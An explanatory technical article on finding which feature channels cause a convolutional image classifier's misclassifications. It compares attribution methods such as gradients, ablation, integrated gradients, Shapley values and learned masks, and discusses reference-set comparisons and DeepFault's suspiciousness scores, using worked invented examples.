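# Finding the feature channels that cause misclassification in convolutional networks

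## What is a feature channel, and when is it defective?

A convolutional neural network is a kind of image classifier. It takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a number, called a class score, for each label it can assign. The label with the highest score is its answer. Developers use these networks to identify faces, read medical scans and steer cars. When the answer is wrong, a developer may want to know which part of the network produced the mistake. One candidate is the feature channel. A network can have several thousand channels, and researchers have proposed methods for finding the few they hold responsible.

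They call this task localization, a term from software testing. A fault-localization tool runs a program against a set of tests and ranks the pieces of code by how likely each is to contain the bug. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied this idea to neural networks in *DeepFault*, which they describe as the first attempt to do so. The analogy is useful, but a channel often isn't right or wrong in the way a line of code is, and this causes much of the subject's difficulty.

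### From pixels to class scores

A filter is a small block of weights, which are numbers learned in training. The network slides the filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. The result at one position is an activation, and the grid of activations from all positions is a feature channel. A convolutional layer has many filters, so it turns one image into a stack of channels, and the next layer's filters slide over that stack. Papers also use the terms "kernel", "unit", "neuron" and "feature map", sometimes for the weights and sometimes for their output.

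VGG-16, a network many of these studies use, has 13 convolutional layers. In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) count 4,224 filters in a ten-class version. Pooling between groups of layers shrinks each grid by replacing every small neighbourhood with a single value, such as its maximum or average. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each a 14-by-14 grid. According to the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the first layers respond to edges and simple textures, and the last ones to objects or parts of objects.

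What happens next depends on the design. In GoogLeNet and ResNet, two other common networks, the output layer works directly on averages of the last channels, a point that *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) makes in explaining why some diagnostic methods suit only certain networks. The network averages each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel, and a final linear layer combines them:

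score(c) = w(c,1)·a(1) + w(c,2)·a(2) + … + w(c,K)·a(K) + b(c)

Here a(k) is the average activation of channel k, w(c,k) is the weight that connects channel k to class c, and b(c) is a constant for class c. VGG-16 has fully connected layers between its last channels and the scores, so no single weight gives the effect of a channel on a class.

For a misclassified image, the quantity to watch is the margin:

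margin = score(wrongly predicted class) − score(true class)

It is positive when the network misclassifies the image, and a change that makes it negative puts the true class ahead of the wrong one.

A gradient is the rate at which one number in the computation changes when another changes slightly. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation measures how fast the error grows or shrinks as that activation rises. Training uses the gradient of a loss, a number that is large when the network assigns the true class a low probability, and repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Once training has converged, these gradients are close to zero on the training images. *Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) therefore computes its gradients on images that the network did not train on.

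### Why researchers diagnose channels

The more familiar way to explain a classifier's answer is a heat map over the image. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) includes a typical example, a photograph of a shipping crate with a trash can in the scene, where several heat-map methods identify the trash can as pushing the network towards the wrong class. This locates the problem in the image, but a developer can't edit the next image a user sends, and the heat map doesn't show which weights to change.

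Each channel has its own weights, which a developer can adjust as a block. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, for example, a filter covers a 3-by-3 window across 512 incoming channels, so it has 4,608 weights, which together produce only one channel.

A developer can also switch a channel off and see what changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, set a channel's output to zero without retraining or otherwise changing the network. Levin and colleagues set to zero both the filter's weights and the biases of the batch normalization layer that follows, which rescales each channel and adds a constant. If the constant stayed, the channel would still pass on a signal.

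Many channels respond to something that a person can name. Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They marked the places where each channel was in the top 1% of its activations, then compared those places with the output of a separate program that outlines objects, materials and colours. The 512 channels of the last convolutional layer included matches for 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One channel responds to airplanes, although "airplane" was not a training label. On a different dataset, that channel's peak activation alone separates airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

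These labels are only approximate. The airplane channel's active region overlaps with the outlined airplanes by only 9.0% (the area they share, divided by the total area they cover together), and the researchers count any overlap of 4% or more as a match. Choi, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Channels of Convolutional Neural Networks*, generated faces that raise or lower a chosen channel's activation. For some channels the faces changed in hair colour or age, and for others in ways that nobody could name. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* cites evidence that each channel helps detect several concepts and that most concepts activate several channels.

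The same looseness can cause errors. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) describes a pattern of activation in GoogLeNet that occurs both for the red stitching of a baseball and for the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark". That pattern is a combination of channels, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts such combinations as units of explanation alongside single channels. The channel is therefore a convenient unit for diagnosis, but not necessarily the natural one.

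### Three meanings of "responsible"

A statement that a channel is responsible for a misclassification can mean at least three things:

- Contribution: the channel raised the wrong class's score relative to the true one on this image.
- Correction: changing the channel would make the network classify this image correctly.
- Defect: changing the channel would correct a whole group of errors without comparable harm to other predictions.

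A network might label a photograph of a house in deep snow "ski resort". In this invented example, "ski resort" scores 9 and "house" scores 7, a margin of 2. A channel that responds to snow has an average activation of 3, and its weights are 1.5 towards "ski resort" and 0.5 towards "house". It adds 4.5 to the "ski resort" score and 1.5 to the "house" score, which shifts the margin by 3 towards the wrong class. Setting the channel to zero reduces the scores to 4.5 and 5.5, which corrects the label to "house", provided that no third class scores higher.

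A snow channel that responds to a photograph of a snowy house is working correctly, even if the network then labels the house a ski resort. The photograph does contain snow, and the network needs that channel to recognize real ski resorts. Bau and colleagues found that the four channels whose removal most damaged their scene classifier's recognition of ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off those four of 512 channels reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. A developer who switched off the snow channel to correct the error on one house would probably make the network worse at recognizing ski resorts. If anything is at fault, it may not be a channel but the final weights, which may tie snow too closely to skiing, or a shortage of snowy houses in the training photographs.

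Removing a channel that contributed to an error does not always correct it. If the snow channel's weight towards "house" had been 1.2, the channel would have added only 0.9 to the margin, and removing it would have left the margin at 1.1 and the answer wrong. Changing a channel that supported the right answer can also correct an error. If a channel for front doors adds 2.5 to "house" and nothing to "ski resort", doubling its activation raises the score for "house" to 9.5 and corrects the classification. A method that looks for the most effective change can therefore select a channel that did not contribute to the error.

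Papers switch freely between these meanings. Eniser and colleagues count how often each neuron is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. They call the neurons whose activity best matches the failures "suspicious", which is fair, but they also call them "responsible" for poor performance and "defective". The counts show that a neuron's activity is associated with failures, but not that it contributes to them. A neuron might be active on many difficult images only because they share a texture, and have almost no effect on the wrong class's score.

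Levin and colleagues rank filters by how strongly the loss depends on their weights, and describe the top ones as responsible, malfunctioning and erroneous. When they switch these filters off, predictions on the misclassified images improve more than when they switch off the same number of random filters. This is evidence that removing the filters corrects errors, but it leaves open how the removal affects images the network had classified correctly, and they note that some of the removed filters may be essential. Choi and colleagues call a channel "defective" if it rises or falls along with a visual attribute that triggers errors, such as pale skin in a face network they deliberately trained to misidentify pale faces. Their test changes the input images but not the channel's weights, so it also doesn't show a defect in the sense above.

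The claim that a channel is defective is the hardest of these to establish, partly because the harm is easy to miss. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most important channels for "ski resort", accuracy on that class fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that removing channels selective for a single class reduces overall accuracy no more than removing other channels. The ski resort result suggests one reason is that an average over hundreds of classes can hide a large drop in one. Any claim that a channel is defective therefore needs a measurement of the harm to each class.

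### Faults with a known location

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a network. It makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The network performs normally on images without the trigger.

Backdoors matter to localization even for people with no interest in attacks, because they provide the only cases in which the channels responsible are known. For an ordinary misclassification, nobody knows which channels caused it, so nobody can check whether a method ranked them correctly. Xiao and colleagues planted backdoors in 1,654 networks, choosing the filters beforehand and recording which ones they used.

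This benchmark rests on the stated assumption that a specific set of neurons carries most of the fault. The assumption is reasonable for backdoors, because an attacker designs a backdoor to leave normal performance intact, which suggests that the planted and ordinary behaviours are largely independent and run through different neurons. That argument doesn't apply to everyday errors. Levin and colleagues studied a network that confuses two breeds of large white dog, the Great Pyrenees and the kuvasz, and they think the filters involved are the ones that matter for telling the breeds apart, but are poorly tuned. Those filters can't be separated from the network's normal work as a planted fault can, so a method that finds backdoors might still do badly on errors like this.

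### What a developer wants from localization

Some developers want to explain why a network misclassified an image. Levin and colleagues traced a network's labelling of a great white shark as a "killer whale" to the highest-ranked filters, and then to the regions of the photograph that drove them, including a seal and a boat. For this kind of explanation, it is enough that a channel contributed to the error, as long as the explanation is true of that image.

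Others want a smaller set of weights to change. In the same study, the researchers adjusted at most 1% of the filters at a time. Because an edited filter affects every later image, the developer needs evidence that the filter is defective, not just that it contributed to an error. The developer also needs to edit the right part of the network. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) first examines whether an error arises in the layers that extract features or in the final layers that turn features into a class.

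A diagnosis can also serve as a warning about similar images, even if it doesn't identify a cause, as long as images with similar channel scores tend to fail together. Levin and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours, by filter scores, of a misclassified dog and found beagles labelled as basset hounds and basset hounds labelled as beagles. The photographs either showed the dog from a high angle or left out its legs, and leg length is a main difference between the two breeds. A developer who learns this can collect more such photographs for retraining or send them to a person to check.

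## How is each channel's contribution to a wrong prediction computed?

In a network that averages each of its last channels and applies one linear layer, the arithmetic of the ski resort example works for every channel at once. The margin is then a sum with one term per channel:

margin = [w(wrong,1) − w(true,1)]·a(1) + … + [w(wrong,K) − w(true,K)]·a(K) + b(wrong) − b(true)

The K terms form an attribution vector, which has one number per channel for how much that channel contributed to a chosen output for one image. Here the output is the margin, so a positive number means that the channel moved the prediction towards the wrong class. The two constants belong to no channel, and the invented example below sets them to zero.

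| Channel | Average activation | Weight to true class | Weight to wrong class | Adds to true score | Adds to wrong score | Adds to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | | 3.2 | 4.05 | 0.85 |

The wrong class's score alone doesn't distinguish channels 1 and 3, which each add 1.8 to it. Channel 1 adds even more to the true class, so switching it off would make the error worse, leaving 1.2 for the true class and 2.25 for the wrong one. Switching off channel 3 would correct the prediction, leaving 2.9 for the true class and 2.25 for the wrong one. No other channel adds more than 0.85 to the wrong class's lead, the amount needed to correct the error by switching off a single channel.

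*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses the same subtraction, but it scores concepts extracted from the network's activations instead of single channels. It splits each margin score into an effect on the predicted class and an effect on the rival class, which separates evidence shared by both classes from evidence that favours one. The same arithmetic applies to single channels. In the example, channel 1 is shared evidence and channel 3 favours the wrong class.

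### Deeper layers

A channel further from the output has no single weight for each class, because more convolutions, pooling steps and ReLUs lie between it and the class score. Its effect on the score also depends on the values of the other channels. The methods below estimate this effect in different ways.

A channel's activation is a poor substitute for its contribution. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that a highly active unit can lower the output. They computed contributions throughout ResNet-50 and found them concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were.

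A second invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a later unit adds the activations of two channels, A and B, and caps the sum at 1. Channel A has an activation of 1 and channel B has an activation of 0.5, so the unit outputs 1, which is the value to explain. In the formulas, y is the chosen output and A(k,i,j) is the activation of channel k at position (i,j).

The cheapest method multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds up the products over the channel's grid:

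contribution(k) = sum over positions of A(k,i,j) · ∂y/∂A(k,i,j)

One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for all the channels in a layer. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. In the two-channel example, the sum is 1.5, well past the cut-off, so a small change to either channel has no effect, and both gradients and both contributions are zero.

*Grad-CAM* (2016), a method for drawing heat maps, gives each channel a weight equal to its gradient averaged over all positions:

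weight(k) = average over positions of ∂y/∂A(k,i,j)

This weight measures sensitivity rather than contribution, because it leaves out how active the channel was. An inactive channel with a strong connection to the wrong class would get a large weight even though it added nothing. Multiplying the weight by the channel's total activation fixes this. For a network with averaging and one linear layer, the product is the exact contribution w(c,k)·a(k).

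Ablation, which switches a channel off, measures the effect of a large change directly:

contribution(k) = y(all channels) − y(channel k set to zero)

Ablation-CAM, another heat-map method, divides this drop by y(all channels). Each channel needs its own forward pass, which means hundreds or even thousands of passes per image, according to *Cluster-CAM* (2023). Ablation can also miss a channel when others make up for its absence. In the two-channel example, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0.5, but removing B has no effect.

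Integrated gradients deals with the flat region differently. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, took thirty random images and scaled their pixel values from zero up to normal while recording GoogLeNet's output. The output levelled off for every image, and for most of them it did so at about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before conversion to probabilities levelled off too, as did the activations in intermediate layers. The gradient at the real image therefore describes a region where the network has mostly stopped responding. Their remedy is to average the gradients along the whole path from a baseline to the real input. On a hidden layer, this becomes

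contribution(k) = sum over positions of [A(k,i,j) − A′(k,i,j)] · (average of ∂y/∂A(k,i,j) along the path from A′ to A)

where A′ stands for the activations at the baseline. Melander and colleagues describe two choices of path. One runs in a straight line between the two sets of activations. The other fades in the image itself and follows the hidden activations wherever they go, which is usually a curve, so the averaging has to weight each gradient by how much the activation changes at that step. With either path, the contributions of a full layer add up to the difference between the output for the real image and the output at the baseline.

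In the two-channel example with a baseline of zero, the sum reaches the cut-off two-thirds of the way along the path. The gradient is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so A receives 0.67 and B receives 0.33.

Relevance propagation starts with the output and hands it back through the network layer by layer. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes it as assigning a relevance score to each neuron and passing the scores backward by rules specific to each type of layer. The basic rule divides the relevance of a unit among its inputs in proportion to what each supplied:

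relevance(i) = sum over units j of [z(i,j) / total input to j] · relevance(j)

Here z(i,j) is the activation of unit i times its weight towards unit j. A channel's score is the sum of the scores across its grid. In the example, A supplied twice as much as B, so they again receive 0.67 and 0.33. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that the scores depend on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. This cannot happen with integrated gradients on the input.

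Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. Switch the channels on one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when channel k joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

contribution(k) = average over orders of [y(earlier channels and k) − y(earlier channels)]

If channel A is added first, it contributes 1 and channel B contributes 0. If B is added first, each contributes 0.5. Averaged over both orders, A contributes 0.75 and B contributes 0.25. Calculating these averages exactly is infeasible for the 512 channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, so Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, sampled 10,000 random orders per image to get a reference value.

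Jung and Oh also tested DeepLIFT as a shortcut. It makes one backward pass, as gradient methods do, but replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the ratio of the unit's total change from the baseline to the total change in its input. In the two-channel example, that ratio is 1 divided by 1.5, which gives the channels scores of 0.67 and 0.33. Deep SHAP, the best-known approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, builds on the same backward pass and usually averages the result over a set of background images instead of using a single baseline. Jung and Oh note that DeepLIFT's scores get further from the true Shapley values as they pass through more nonlinear layers, so the shortcut is most reliable close to the output.

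| Method | Baseline | Cost for one image and one layer | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | usually zero | one forward and one backward pass | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM weight | none | one forward and one backward pass | 0 | 0 |
| Single-channel ablation | zero or the channel's average | one forward pass per channel | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | zero, or activations for a black image | one forward and one backward pass per step | 0.67 | 0.33 |
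| Relevance propagation | none stated; silent units receive nothing | one forward and one backward pass | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values | zero | one forward pass per channel for each sampled order | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| DeepLIFT | zero | one forward and one backward pass | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Only the methods in the last four rows account for the full output of 1. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, all the methods agree except the Grad-CAM weight, which still has to be multiplied by the activation, and Ablation-CAM, which divides its score. The choice of method therefore hardly matters for the last channels of a ResNet, where the one that needs the least compute is exact. A baseline other than zero would change the scores even there, and whether zero is a sensible way to represent an absent channel is a separate problem.

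Adding up a channel's grid can also hide large positive and negative contributions that cancel out. A channel with +5 in one part of the image and −4.8 in another has a net contribution of 0.2, so it seems unimportant. Melander and colleagues totalled the positive and negative contributions separately and found that, in early layers, channels with large positive totals tended to have large negative totals as well. This link weakened towards the output. For early layers, it is therefore worth keeping both totals.

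### How much the choice of method matters

Jung and Oh measured how closely several scores that need little computation match sampled Shapley values in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. On 500 ImageNet photographs, DeepLIFT reached 0.980, Ablation-CAM 0.972 and Grad-CAM's weights only 0.489. Part of that gap arises because a Grad-CAM weight leaves out the activation, which a Shapley value includes, so the 0.489 does not measure how well gradient times activation would match. On two other collections of photographs, DeepLIFT scored 0.918 and 0.924, and Ablation-CAM 0.888 and 0.908. Ablating one channel at a time therefore approximates Shapley values well near the output, with far less computation.

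There is less evidence from deeper layers, and it is less consistent. *NeurFlow* (2025) compared methods for scoring the links between neurons in different layers of image classifiers. Integrated gradients had higher correlations than relevance propagation, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Only Gradient SHAP, a similar method that samples its baselines, did about as well.

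*LAYA* (2025), which scores whole layers instead of channels, found almost no difference between gradient times activation and integrated gradients on small pictures of clothing. Their rank correlations in its test of faithfulness were 0.896 and 0.891. On a harder set of artworks, both fell to about 0.43. Removing the layer that gradient times activation ranked first reduced the network's confidence on the artworks by 0.57, compared with 0.47 for integrated gradients, so integrated gradients was no more reliable even though it takes more computation.

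The ranking of methods can also reverse. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* reports that relevance propagation beat integrated gradients on every architecture it tested, although those networks process gene data, not photographs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that the results of all the methods it compared on image classifiers depended strongly on the layer, so the best method for the last layer may not be the best for the fifth.

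Computing time may decide the choice of method in practice. On one graphics processor, Melander and colleagues needed 293 milliseconds per image for integrated gradients with ten steps in all 16 blocks of ResNet-50, and 93 milliseconds for a version of gradient times activation. For 50,000 images, that is about 4.1 hours and 1.3 hours. It is reasonable to screen the channels with the faster method and then ablate the few that score highest, to check directly whether removing them changes the prediction.

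### Learned channel masks

All of these methods score each channel separately, but an error may depend on a group of channels, and the highest-scoring channels may not form the most effective group. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) search for the group directly.

They worked with a layer of GoogLeNet that has 528 channels, each a 14-by-14 grid. A mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each channel. The procedure multiplies every channel by its number, passes the result through the rest of the network and reads off the score of a chosen class. For a fixed number of channels n, it looks for the mask that keeps the score as high as possible:

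maximize over m: score(masked channels) − λ · (distance between the sorted mask and a list of 528 − n zeros followed by n ones)²

The second term is a penalty that pushes each mask value toward 0 or 1. It is computed on the values sorted from smallest to largest, and it is zero only when exactly n of them equal 1 and the rest equal 0. Because of the sorting, the penalty doesn't determine which channels to keep. The factor λ starts at zero, so the search can first explore partial masks, and rises to 1,500 over the first 150 of 300 steps.

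Fong and colleagues repeated the search for 21 values of n, from 1 to 528, and took the smallest n at which the score was at least as high as in the intact network. In their illustrated example, 25 channels were enough. The procedure requires roughly 6,000 forward and backward passes through the upper part of the network for a single image.

If 25 channels match the score of all 528, then the other 503 together added nothing to the score or even lowered it. A mask can raise a class's score by removing the channels that lower it. The mask therefore identifies a group of channels that is sufficient once those channels are removed, which is different from dividing the full network's score among all its channels.

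The choice of target affects the result here too. In the four-channel example, every channel adds to the wrong class's score, so the mask has to keep all four to preserve the full 4.05. With the margin as the target, the smallest mask contains only channel 3, which alone reaches 1.5, more than the original 0.85. Fong and colleagues used a class score, but the procedure can also use a margin.

For correcting errors, it is more relevant to search in reverse, for the smallest group of channels whose removal makes the margin negative. Fong and colleagues define this deletion search for image regions, but their channel experiments look for groups that preserve the score. They warn that an unrestricted search for image changes with a large effect tends to find unnatural ones that exploit the network's weaknesses. They guard against this by requiring smooth masks for image regions. Smoothness has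 no meaning for channels because they have no natural order, so the channel version's only safeguard is the limit on the number of channels.

The evidence for the channel masks is mostly visual. Fong and colleagues generated images that reproduce the activations with and without the mask, and the masked versions show more clearly the features typical of the class. They also averaged the masks of all validation images in a class to find its most important channel. Averaging the masks over a group of similar errors would be a natural way to look for a shared cause, but a channel that is important for the class would rank high whether or not it is faulty.

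### A sparse model of the channels

Mask-learning methods learn a new mask for each image. Cui, Wang and Wang (2019), in *CHIP*, instead use a large collection of images to learn one fixed weight for each pair of channel and class. In effect, this gives any layer the kind of weight table that a network with averaging has only at its end.

The method places a gate after every channel in the layer, which lets the channel through when open and sets it to zero when closed. For each trial, it randomly chooses how many gates to open and then which ones. It runs an image through the altered network and records each channel's average activation after its gate, along with the probability the network gives to each class. A channel matters to a class if closing the channel's gate tends to lower that class's probability.

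To turn these records into weights, they fit a linear model for each class c:

minimize over w(c): ½ · sum over trials of h · f(c) · [w(c)·z − g(c)]² + λ · sum over k of |w(c,k)|

In this formula, z is the list of gated average activations, and g(c) is the probability of class c in the altered network. The squared term is the error in predicting that probability from the weighted activations. Two factors determine how much each trial counts. The first, h, shrinks as more gates are closed, so networks close to the original count most. The second, f(c), is the intact network's probability of class c for the image, so images that look like the class count most. The last term penalizes the total size of the weights and drives many of them to zero, which makes the model sparse.

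For VGG-16, Cui and colleagues used about 1.3 million training images and 100 altered networks for each image, or about 130 million in total. This is by far the most computation of any method here, and each further layer needs its own run. Once the weights have been fitted, a new image needs only one forward pass. Multiplying each weight by the channel's average activation gives an attribution vector for a class. Subtracting the true class's vector from the wrong class's vector gives an estimate of each channel's contribution to the margin. This margin is a difference in probabilities because the model was fitted to probabilities.

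Their main test measured how well the heat maps locate the object. In 51.45% of validation images, the box around the brightest region missed the object or the predicted label was wrong, compared with 56.47% for Grad-CAM. This is a useful gain, but a map can outline an object correctly even if the channels behind it are poorly ranked.

In a comparison of three classes, bullfrogs and tree frogs shared more of their important channels than tree frogs and zebras did. Networks confuse similar classes most often, so the two classes in a typical error have many important channels in common. A list of the channels that matter for "bullfrog" would therefore include many that matter just as much for "tree frog", like channel 1 in the four-channel example.

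The fitted weights are of limited use for diagnosis. When several channels rise and fall together, the penalty tends to leave one with a nonzero weight and set the rest to zero, so a weight of zero doesn't prove that a channel has no effect. The weights are also fitted to a whole dataset, so they describe what a channel usually does for a class. An error may arise because a channel behaved unusually on one image, in combination with others, which a fixed weight can't capture.

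### Wrong class, margin or loss

The developer chooses what y stands for in the formulas above. The simplest choice is the score of the wrong class, which shows what evidence the network had for its answer but is a poor guide to the error. The four-channel tie is one reason. Another is that adding the same amount to a channel's final weights for every class changes its contribution to the wrong class but no predictions, because every score changes by the same amount. If both weights of channel 4 rose by 2, for example, its contribution to the wrong class would become 2.4, the largest in the table, while its contribution to the margin would still be −0.1 and the network would classify every image as before.

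The margin avoids this and takes little extra computation. For gradient times activation, integrated gradients, Shapley values and undivided ablation, the margin's vector is the wrong class's vector minus the true class's. Ablation-CAM's scores can't be subtracted this way because it divides each class's scores by a different total. When Melander and colleagues used the difference between the top two classes as the target in ResNet-50, the contributions were about as concentrated as with the top class alone. For a misclassified image, that difference is the margin only if the true class came second.

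The margin ignores any third class that might end up with the highest score. Probabilities account for every class, because the softmax function computes each probability from the scores of all classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) confirms that the gradient of a class's probability is a weighted contrast with the other classes, while the gradient of its score is not. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) nevertheless uses scores for gradient-based methods and probabilities for the heat-map family that includes Grad-CAM, so the better target may depend on the method.

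The training loss is also a contrast. For the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, the gradient in the last layer is

∂loss/∂a(k) = sum over wrong classes c of p(c) · [w(c,k) − w(true,k)]

where p(c) is the probability of class c. It is an average of the gradients of all the margins, in which likelier wrong answers count for more. With only two classes, it ranks the channels exactly as the margin does. With more, it can point elsewhere. Suppose that the network gives 50% to the wrong answer it chose and 40% to another wrong class, and that a channel adds 2 to the second of these and nothing to the other classes. The channel contributed nothing to the margin between the chosen answer and the true class, but gradient times activation on the loss gives it 0.8.

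The loss is therefore suitable for finding everything that lowers the true class's probability, and the margin for explaining one particular confusion. The two also differ when a developer compares a failing image with correctly classified ones. The probabilities in the formula add up to 1 − p(true), so the gradient of the loss almost vanishes on an image that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence. The gradient of the margin does not shrink in this way.

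Whatever the target, multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a large contribution only if the channel was active, so it reveals channels that responded too strongly but can miss those that responded too weakly. Channel 2 in the example was barely active and contributed −0.35, which looks harmless. However, its gradient is −0.7, the strongest of any channel in favour of the true class, and raising its activation from 0.5 to just above 1.71 would correct the image. If channel 2 failed to respond to something in the photograph, it is as plausible a cause of the error as channel 3, but only the gradient without the multiplication reveals this. The loss gradients that Levin and colleagues use are also not multiplied by the activation, so a filter near the top of their list may have responded too strongly or too weakly.

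## How can a faulty channel be told from one that is merely important?

An attribution vector shows how much each channel contributed to an error, but not whether that contribution was unusual. Channel 3 in the four-channel example added 1.5 to the margin, more than any other channel. If it adds about 1.5 on every image of the true class, and the network classifies nearly all of them correctly, that contribution doesn't explain why it misclassified this one. Most methods therefore compare a channel's behaviour on misclassified images with its behaviour on a reference set, usually of correctly classified images.

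The simplest version expresses the difference in standard deviations:

deviation(k) = [contribution(k) on the failing image − mean contribution(k) in the reference set] / standard deviation of contribution(k) in the reference set

Every image needs the same target. If the network labelled a tree frog "bullfrog", the contributions for each reference image must also be to the "bullfrog" score minus the "tree frog" score, whatever the image shows. Suppose that correctly classified images of the true class give these invented reference values:

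| Channel | Failing image | Reference mean | Reference standard deviation | Difference | Deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.85 | −1.0 | | 1.85 | |

Channel 3 is 3 standard deviations from its mean, while channel 1 is only 0.2 from its own. The comparison also shows that channel 2 responded weakly, which gradient times activation alone did not reveal. Channel 2 normally lowers the margin by 0.9 but here lowered it by only 0.35, so it contributes 0.55 to the difference in margin.

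However, the comparison would find differences even in a network without any defect. The reference images all have negative margins because the network classifies them correctly, while the failing image has a positive one. The per-channel differences must add up to the gap between these margins, which is 1.85 in the example. The comparison is useful for showing whether a few channels account for most of the gap or hundreds each contribute a little.

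A channel can also be high in one of the last two columns and low in the other. For example, a shift of 0.05 is too small to matter here, but it would put a channel that normally varies by only 0.01 five deviations out. A developer should look for channels that are high in both columns.

Several methods use some form of this comparison. Levin and colleagues standardize filters' gradient scores, Model Doctor builds a profile of channels for each class, and SHARPEN uses differences in Deep SHAP scores.

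### Which images to compare with

The result depends heavily on the reference set. Suppose that channel 3 contributes 1.5 to the wrongly predicted class, and that its contribution over correctly classified images of that class has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The 1.5 is then 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is ordinary. If the reference set is instead all images, with a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, the 1.5 is 2 standard deviations above the mean.

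In the ski resort example, a comparison with other houses would pick out the snow channel, because few photographs of houses contain much snow. A comparison with real ski resorts would not pick out that channel, but it might show that a channel for mountains responded too weakly. A comparison with all images might pick out both the snow channel and the channels for houses, since most photographs contain neither snow nor houses.

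None of these comparisons shows that the snow channel is faulty, because they don't distinguish a channel that responds wrongly from one that responds correctly to an unusual photograph. To distinguish the two, the developer needs reference images with the same unusual content, such as snowy houses that the network labels correctly. If the snow channel contributes just as much in those images, its response is normal and the cause lies elsewhere. There may be very few such images, though.

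### Chance findings among thousands of channels

In a large network, a score three standard deviations above the mean is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many filters can reach it by chance. If the scores followed a normal distribution, 0.135% of them would be more than 3 deviations above the mean. In a network with 25,000 filters, that is about 34 filters per image on average, even if nothing is wrong. Counting scores equally far below the mean doubles the number.

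The threshold would have to be about 4.6 standard deviations to keep the chance of even one false alarm among 25,000 filters below 5%, and that figure assumes a large reference set. With only ten reference images, the estimated means and standard deviations are so uncertain that more than 200 filters would pass the threshold of 3 by chance. Real channel scores also aren't normally distributed. Many channels are inactive on most images and respond strongly to a few, which makes extreme values more common. And because channels are correlated, false alarms come in groups, so a long list of flagged channels may reflect a single coincidence.

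Studying a group of similar errors helps identify a faulty channel. An activation 1 standard deviation above the channel's reference mean would be unremarkable on a single image, but if the channel is that high on each of 25 independent failing images, its average is 5 standard errors above the reference mean. Frames from the same video are not independent, so 25 of them would count for little more than one image. The developer can also select channels using half of the errors and check whether they stand out on the other half.

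### DeepFault

DeepFault compares groups of images, but it replaces the size of each response with a yes or no. Eniser and colleagues run a set of test images through the network and count four things for each neuron:

- af: it was active and the network was wrong
- nf: it was inactive and the network was wrong
- ap: it was active and the network was right
- np: it was inactive and the network was right

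They do this separately for each class, because images of the same class produce similar activity. They then turn the four counts into a suspiciousness score, using one of three formulas from software testing:

Tarantula = [af / (af + nf)] / [af / (af + nf) + ap / (ap + np)]

Ochiai = af / √[(af + nf) · (af + ap)]

D* = af³ / (ap + nf)

Tarantula compares how often the neuron is active on failing images with how often it is active on passing ones. Ochiai combines the share of failures in which the neuron was active with the share of images activating it that were failures. D* gives the most weight to the number of failures in which the neuron was active, raising it to an adjustable exponent, which Eniser and colleagues set to 3.

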